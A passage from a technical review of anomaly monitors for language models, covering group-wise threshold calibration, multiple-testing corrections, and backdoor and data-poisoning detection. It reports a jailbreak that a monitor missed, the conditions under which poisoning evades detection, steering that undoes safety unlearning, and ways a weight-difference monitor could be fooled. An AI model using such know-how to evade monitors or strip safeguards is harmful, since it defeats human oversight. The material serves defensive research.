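All of these guarantees limit false alarms, but none ensures that the monitor catches anything. Chen and colleagues ran a known attack on Llama 3 8B with their shared-mask detector set to its working threshold. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful tasks, and the detector flagged none of them, even though the attack was designed only to overcome the model's refusals, without regard to the anomaly score.

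### Groups with too few examples

The easiest choice for a small group is to use the overall threshold. Another is to merge it with other groups. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested merging on image classifiers. Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible labels, leaving out any label whose score is above a threshold. Each class corresponds to a group, and leaving out the correct label corresponds to a false alarm on a harmless input. With one threshold for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a target of leaving out the correct label 10% of the time, the sets left it out 10.2% of the time overall, but 49.2% of the time for water jugs and 0.8% for flamingos.

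Their method, clustered conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Split the calibration examples into two parts.
2. Using the first part, describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Run k-means on these descriptions, giving more weight to classes with more examples.
4. Using the second part, pool the scores in each cluster of classes and set one threshold by the rank rule. Classes with too few examples to describe get the overall threshold.

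The method merges classes whose scores have similar distributions, regardless of what the classes represent. In a language model monitor, arithmetic and recipes could share a threshold even if their centroids were far apart.

The guarantee covers each cluster as a whole. It also holds for each class in a cluster if the classes have the same score distribution. If the share of scores below any given threshold differs by at most ε between classes, each class's error rate is at most α + ε. With a target α of 5% and an ε of 3 percentage points, the limit is 8%.

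The table shows results on ImageNet with a simple score based on the classifier's probabilities. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between a class's coverage (how often the set includes the correct label) and the 90% target.

| Examples per class | One threshold | One threshold per class | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
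| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With 10 examples per class, separate thresholds did worse than a single one. They were also so loose that the average set contained 354 of the 1,000 labels, compared with 2.5 for the clustered method. A monitor with thresholds that loose would let many harmful inputs pass.

A better score can help as much as extra thresholds. With a score designed to give more even coverage across images, a single threshold had a gap of 2.6 points at 20 examples per class, the same as the clustered method's. An engineer could try something similar by dividing each anomaly score by the typical score in its group before setting thresholds.

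Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than 10 examples, clustering the classes when they have around 20 to 75 examples each, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100. They warn that these boundaries depend on the data. The figures assume a 10% target error rate. The relative error in the rate depends on the number of examples multiplied by the target, so a 1% target needs about ten times as many examples.

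*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that merging still divides the data, which limits its usefulness when most groups are rare. An engineer can also merge groups by a known hierarchy, for example putting all programming languages together. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that merging by score distribution is best for conformal prediction, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the process.

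*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes a third option, which is to use a threshold between the group's own and the overall one. If the overall threshold is 10 and a small group's own threshold is 16, weighting them equally gives 13. This reduces the effect of a few odd examples, but the guarantee then applies only to the overall rate.

*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the average of the groups' rates, weighting every group equally. In the two-group example at the start, that average is 32%, so this target would make visible a problem that can't be seen from the 5% figure.

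### Several monitors on one input

If each input goes only to its nearest group's monitor, a 5% false alarm rate in every group gives 5% overall. But false alarms add up when several monitors check the same input, such as one for each group of neurons. Twelve independent monitors with a false alarm rate of 1% each raise at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, of harmless inputs.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target by the number of monitors. To keep the total at 1%, each of the twelve monitors gets a target of 0.083%. Under the rank rule, each monitor then needs at least 1,199 harmless examples instead of 99.

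The total false alarm rate depends on how often the monitors raise false alarms together. Without correction, it would be 1% if all twelve always did and 12% if no two ever did. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total within its target in every case, but it is stricter than necessary when monitors tend to raise alarms together. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) describes the Hochberg procedure, which detects more but is valid only under certain kinds of dependence. With a total target of 1%, for example, the Hochberg procedure raises an alarm if all twelve monitors reach their 1% level, even if none reaches the 0.083% level that Bonferroni requires.

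Calibrating the monitors jointly requires no assumptions about their dependence. An engineer can rank each monitor's score against one set of harmless inputs, keep only the most extreme of the twelve ranks for each input, and choose a threshold for that rank using a second set. The second set shows how often the monitors agree, and 99 examples in it are enough for the basic guarantee at 1%.

A different correction is useful when reviewers have to read a large batch of flagged inputs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It starts by giving each input a p-value:

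p = (1 + number of harmless examples with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

For m inputs and a target of α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose five inputs have p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. With a target of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three inputs. The Bonferroni correction would apply the limit of 0.02 to all five and flag only the first two.

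These p-values are not independent, because they all use the same harmless examples. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works on average because the dependence is positive, meaning that a low p-value for one input makes low values for the others more likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same result. But the dependence raises the false alarm rate of Fisher's test, which combines the p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomaly. With three times as many new inputs as harmless examples, the rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

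The proof covers one monitor reading many independent inputs, but not twelve monitors reading one input, because their dependence comes from the network and may not have the required form. Detecting rare harms also takes a lot of data. To flag 100 of 100,000 inputs at a 10% false discovery rate, the procedure needs p-values of 0.0001 or less, which require at least 9,999 harmless examples.

### Correcting each group's scores with a few labels

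Even a well-calibrated threshold can fail when users send new kinds of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two harmless domains they hadn't used in fitting: HellaSwag, with about 10,000 questions on how a passage continues, and a set of about 44,000 conversations in which people ask for help. At the threshold that gave 5% false alarms on familiar safe inputs, the shared-mask detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. On three of the six models, its AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning it scored harmless inputs as more anomalous than harmful ones more often than not.

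They then replaced each input's score s with a·s + b, using a separate a and b for each group. This can reorder inputs from different groups. For example, if a is 1 in both groups and b is −6 in the first and 3 in the second, a score of 8 in the first group becomes 2, while a score of 4 in the second becomes 7. Using the same a and b for all groups, with a positive a, would keep the inputs in the same order and leave AUROC unchanged.

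Fitting the pairs takes labels. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the unsafe inputs (about 3,100), 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540) and half of the familiar safe ones. They first fitted one pair, a₀ and b₀, to all the labelled examples. Each group's pair then minimises

Σ w × loss + λ[(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²]

The loss is large when the corrected score disagrees with the label, and the weights w compensate for the different sampling rates. The second term pulls small groups towards the overall fit, so a group without labels keeps a₀ and b₀. A group's a can be negative, which helps where harmful inputs lie closer to the centroid than safe ones.

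The table gives the AUROC on the remaining inputs. These figures aren't comparable with the detectors' earlier results, where only familiar safe inputs counted as harmless.

| Model | Shared mask, uncorrected | Shared mask, corrected | Learned masks, corrected | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
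| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.953 |

After the correction, the shared-mask detector flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless inputs on any model. It caught 68% to 98% of the unsafe inputs at the same threshold, compared with 0% to 30% before. About ten labelled examples of each new kind were enough to raise its AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

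The correction works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs are concentrated in different groups, so it can lower the scores in groups with many new harmless inputs without hiding most of the unsafe ones. Depending on the model, two to nine groups contained half of the unsafe inputs, and one to three other groups contained half of the new harmless ones.

This is good evidence that group membership carries information that distance alone does not. But it also means the correction may work partly as a list of dangerous groups. One group on Llama 3 8B contained 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones, and a large b for that group would flag nearly every input in it, whatever its score. A rule that used only the group would be a useful comparison. The labelled examples also came from the same datasets as the test inputs. Inputs from a third harmless domain might fall into a group the correction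 treats as dangerous, and a new kind of harm might fall into one it treats as safe.

The corrected detectors no longer depend on safe data alone, which makes the supervised probe a natural comparison. The detector with learned masks beat the probe on all six models, by 0.006 to 0.023, and the shared-mask detector beat it on four. But the comparison is fair only if the probe was also trained on labelled examples from the two new domains. Otherwise, the detectors had information that the probe lacked, which could easily explain such small leads. These results therefore don't establish that grouping beats a probe.

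### When to recalibrate

Fine-tuning is one reason to recalibrate thresholds. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) discusses evidence that, after a model update, a fixed probe can rank inputs much as before while a threshold set for 5% false alarms produces a different rate. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it wouldn't reveal the change. One repair is to choose a new threshold that reproduces the old decisions on harmless inputs, but this restores the rate only if those inputs come from the population used to validate the old threshold. In a grouped monitor, fine-tuning can also move inputs from one group to another, so the group assignments need checking before the thresholds.

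A change of users or product can do as much damage. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.67% on test data from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A rate that high had only a 0.17% chance of occurring if the calibration and test data came from the same source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a larger failure in a language model that checks AI-written medical notes for omissions. The checker flagged 2% to 4% of complete notes in held-out tests, but at the same threshold it flagged 30% to 71% of real notes with no known omissions, depending on the product that wrote them. A new threshold reduced false alarms to 5.2%, and the checker then caught 25.3% of the notes with omissions.

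The mix of traffic can change even if each group's inputs stay the same. If the troublesome group in the opening example grows from 5% to 20% of traffic, a shared threshold's overall false positive rate rises from 5% to 14%. If each group has its own threshold, set to give a 5% false positive rate, the overall rate stays at 5% whatever the mix. Small groups that use a merged or overall threshold don't get this benefit.

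Tracking the share of inputs that fall into each group gives an early warning and needs no labels. Chen and colleagues compared these shares with those in the training data, using the total variation distance, which is the fraction of inputs that would have to change groups to make the shares match. On five models, the distance was 0.10 to 0.17 for familiar safe inputs, 0.62 to 0.73 for unsafe ones and 0.76 to 0.90 for the new harmless domains. An operator therefore can't tell from a large shift whether the new inputs are harmful, so someone has to read a sample of them before using the new inputs to recalibrate. If harmful inputs get into the calibration data, they raise the threshold and make similar inputs easier to miss.

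## Treating groups differently when changing a network

Engineers also use groups to decide which training examples to delete, how heavily to prune each layer, or which neurons to switch off. Most of these changes have an obvious uniform version to compare against, such as pruning every layer by the same amount, so the gain from grouping is often easier to measure than it is for alarms.

### Finding poisoned training examples

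Someone who can add to a network's training data can plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network then recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes any stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the planted examples one class at a time:

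1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activation vector for every training example.
2. Within each class, reduce the vectors to 10 dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means.
3. Retrain the network without one of the groups, then let the new network label the examples in it. If it gives them some other label more often than their own, treat the group as poisoned.

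Splitting by class matters because a stop sign with a sticker produces activations close to those of other stop signs. It therefore looks ordinary among all the training data but stands out among the images labeled as speed limit signs.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. To repair the network, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave the poisoned examples their true labels and continued training. After 14 passes through the relabelled examples, the error rate fell from about a third to at most 1.6% in every class. Retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

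Retraining to check each group is slow, so they also tried the silhouette score. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no threshold reliably separates the two. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a worse overlap for triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. Many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included the trigger.

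In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) rank the examples in each class rather than splitting them. They subtract the class's average activation vector from each example's vector, find the direction along which the vectors vary most (the leading singular direction), and score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the network. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the engineer expects.

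This works only if the poisoned examples stand far enough apart. Tran and colleagues proved that the ranking separates nearly all of them if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. With σ equal to 1, the averages must be 7.7 apart if 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5 apart if 1% is. A few examples add little variance, so unless they are very far away, the leading direction may follow some natural difference between clean images.

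They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 500 poisoned images to one of its ten classes, which have 5,000 images each. In their main results, the networks misclassified 90% to 99.9% of images with the trigger. The method then removed all but 0 to 7 of the poisoned images, and after retraining the error was within one percentage point of a network trained on clean data. The method removes 750 images from each class, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted images are harmless. Accuracy on ordinary images was still between 92% and 93%.

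### When poisoned examples stop standing apart

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with five training runs per setting. The table gives averages.

| Data | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images caught by clustering | AUROC of spectral ranking |
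|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

Both methods fail in the last row, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images with the trigger. The clustering method flagged a group only if it made up at most 35% of its class. It needs a rule like this because k-means splits clean classes too, but the rule misses the poisoned group when half the class is poisoned.

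Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral ranking failed, but the reason may be how the ranking computes scores. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the class average lies a tenth of the way from the clean group to the poisoned one. The poisoned examples are then nine times as far from the average as the clean ones, and their scores, which are squared, are 81 times as high. If half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the groups, and both get the same scores however far apart they are.

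The AUROC on the X-rays fell for a different reason. Tamang replaced each score with its rank within the class, so the highest-ranked image in a clean class looks as suspicious as the highest-ranked one in the poisoned class. With this scaling, even a perfect ranking inside the target class would give AUROCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, almost exactly what the experiment found. The spectral method had separated the poisoned images, but putting both classes on the same scale hid that separation.

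False alarms also depended on the random seed, which was the only difference between the five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged about 3% of the images in two runs and none in the other three.

The settings matter as much for models that process computer code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 versions of the spectral method against nine attacks, each of which succeeded every time without a defence. In one case, the best settings cut the attack's success rate to 4.3%, while the usual settings left it at 100%. In another, even the best settings left it at 99%. The best number of singular directions depended on how much of the data was poisoned, which a defender rarely knows in advance. Using at least ten worked much better when 1% was poisoned, but fewer than ten worked slightly better at 5% and 10%.

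Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed correlated only weakly with the defence's success (rank correlation 0.31), while the share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly (0.76). A few remaining poisoned examples can be enough to keep a backdoor working.

### Pruning each layer by its exponent

Pruning usually removes the same share of weights from every layer. In *AlphaPruning*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) vary this share between layers using the tail exponent α of each weight matrix's spectrum. They average α over the matrices in each layer and remove a larger share from layers with a high average, which they regard as less well trained. They adjust the shares so that the total number of weights removed is the same as in uniform pruning.

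The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-7B with 70% of its weights removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the unpruned model scores 5.7. Wanda and SparseGPT are two methods for choosing which weights to remove within a layer.

| Basis for each layer's share | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same share everywhere | 85.8 | 26.3 |
| Largest singular value | 246.8 | 29.0 |
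| Sum of squared weights | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| Stable rank (sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest squared value) | 41.2 | 24.9 |
| Entropy of the spectrum | 41.2 | 22.0 |
| Outlier activations (OWL) | 24.6 | 19.5 |
| Exponent α | 23.9 | 18.5 |

Treating layers differently helps a lot here, but most of the gain doesn't depend on α. OWL, an earlier method based on unusually large activations, achieves 99% of the improvement with Wanda and 88% with SparseGPT. The simpler scores based on weights alone do worse than α, and allocating pruning across layers by their largest singular value does worse than pruning every layer equally.

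The benefit also shrinks after further training. Lu and colleagues pruned the same model with SparseGPT and then trained a small adapter to recover the lost performance. With 70% of the weights removed, perplexity was 10.95 with shares based on α and 11.21 with equal shares. With 50% removed, perplexity was 6.79 and 6.86, respectively.

Giving each matrix its own share worked less well than giving one share to the whole layer. The right treatment also depends on the compression method. When Lu and colleagues compressed the model by dropping small singular values, compressing the heavy-tailed layers more worked better, which is the opposite of the pruning rule. A low α therefore doesn't mean that a layer should be protected from every kind of change.

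### Setting weight decay by exponent

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) uses α during training to set weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Every 500 steps, it recomputes α for each matrix and gives matrices with a higher α stronger decay. The decay ranges from 0.67 to 3 or 5 times a base value. The Q and K matrices usually get the weakest decay and the MLP matrices the strongest.

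They trained models of four sizes with three base values. The table compares the best perplexity for each method.

| Parameters | Uniform decay | Decay set by α | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.39 | 31.56 | 2.6% |
| 135 million | 22.99 | 22.55 | 1.9% |
| 350 million | 16.74 | 16.66 | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 14.66 | 14.55 | 0.8% |

The method beat uniform decay at every base value and size, but the total amount of decay wasn't equal. Most of the allowed range lies above the base value, so the average matrix may get more decay than in the uniform run. For the two smaller models, the best uniform value was the largest one tried, so a larger one might have closed part of the gap. For the two larger models, the best uniform value was in the middle of the range, so the comparison is fairer, and the gain is under 1%.

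Treating groups differently can give worse results than treating them all the same if the rule for doing so is poor. AdaDecay, an earlier method that sets each matrix's weight decay from the size of its gradients, reached only 15.35 on the largest model.

### Monitoring and steering what fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for backdoors in a fine-tuned language model without any of its training data. They need only the model and the base model it came from:

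1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, for each layer's O matrix and the matrix that compresses the MLP's output.
2. Take the 20 leading singular vectors on the output side of each difference. These are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what the matrix writes.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
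4. Raise an alarm when any token of a new input falls outside the range for any direction.

This resembles the box monitors for image classifiers, with directions from the weights in place of neurons. Each direction has its own range, so a large change along one of them can't be averaged away. With t directions and n − 1 ordinary conversations, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan don't monitor the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a model with 32 layers. With 45,000 conversations, this limit is about 5%. The measured rate was below 1%, probably because many directions raise false alarms on the same inputs.

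In eight of nine backdoor settings, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%. It flagged only 70% for a new model with rare trigger words, so little of the shortfall comes from the suggested reason, which was that the ninth model's trigger words, such as "2024", were common in ordinary conversations.

On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, monitoring the separate directions caught 98.7% to 100% of the triggered prompts. A monitor that combines everything into one number, the size of the difference between the two models' activations, did worse. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 97% and 96% on two models but only 12%, 52% and 20% on the other three. Separate treatment helped much more here than it did with the detectors fitted to safe text, though this test covers one type of backdoor.

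Steering can use the same directions. If a is an activation vector and u is a direction of length 1, replacing a with a − (a·u)u removes the part of a that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge. Steering one of them restored 77% of its original performance on biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions, with little effect on a general knowledge test. On another model, steering plus a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. The method can undo safety training as well as suppress a backdoor.

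The method recognised questions about forgotten topics 91% and 95% of the time on two such models, but only 36% of the time on a third. An attacker could reorder the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the base weights gives a meaningless result, although the size of the difference would reveal the reordering. When the method used the weights alone, without a base model, its results ranged from perfect to near random. The monitor also widens a direction's range after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger could go undetected. An operator should review each flagged input before allowing the range to grow.

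### Switching off a group of neurons

Switching off a group can change a specific behaviour. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups the neurons that matter for one prompt, and tests the groups on the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off most groups, by setting their outputs to zero, had little effect. But switching off a group for the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off a "Dallas, Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, while switching off a group that suppresses southern capitals raised it to 98.4%.

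These groups have clear effects on one question, but a group can support several tasks. The multiplication group that Shilov and colleagues found also helps with division, prime factors and converting kilometres to miles. An engineer who switched it off to stop the model multiplying would probably damage all of these. Shilov and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency only on prompts where at least one of the group's neurons was among the most influential in its layer, so their tests wouldn't reveal damage to unrelated text.

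Redundancy causes the opposite problem, a change that does too little. Shilov and colleagues removed four of the six neurons in the "an" group, including the strongest, and the remaining two kept the model's predictions close to the original, with a KL divergence of about 0.2. Someone trying to disable this behaviour could therefore switch off most of the group and achieve very little. Scaling the neurons down instead of removing them may have even less effect until it covers the whole group.

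Switching off more neurons doesn't always change the prediction more, either. On random prompts ending in "an", switching off nearly all the MLP neurons in the group's six layers gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from switching off the group's six neurons alone. The other neurons probably push the prediction elsewhere once the six no longer oppose them, so the effect of an ablation includes how the rest of the network responds.

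### Comparing with random groups of equal size

Any intervention on a large enough part of a network will change its behaviour, so to show that the grouping matters, researchers need to make the same change to random groups with the same number of members in each layer. In the earlier tests of attention heads, for example, freezing random heads in GPT-Neo 125M damaged copying nearly as much as freezing the group did.

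A random control group of the same size as the real group is a weak comparison if most of its members do nothing. Of the 86,016 neurons in the "an" group's layers, only 30 count as the most influential on a given prompt. Six neurons chosen at random have about a 0.2% chance of including any of those 30. Outperforming such a group shows only that the real group contains active neurons. A stricter control would use neurons that are about as influential as the real group's on the same prompts. Swapping members between discovered groups, as Shilov and colleagues did, comes closer to this.

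A group with no special role has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random groups. Across 5,281 such groups, about 264 would pass this test by luck, so a large study needs more random groups or a second test on new prompts. Researchers should also measure the damage to unrelated tasks for both kinds of group, since a real group is useful for control only if it changes the chosen behaviour more than a random group does without causing more damage to those tasks.

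The same control works for layers and directions. For pruning, the control shuffles the values of α between layers, which keeps the total and spread of the pruning the same but breaks the link to each layer's spectrum. For steering, it removes an equal number of random directions from the same layers. If the control does as well as the original method, the gain came from uneven treatment rather than from the groups.
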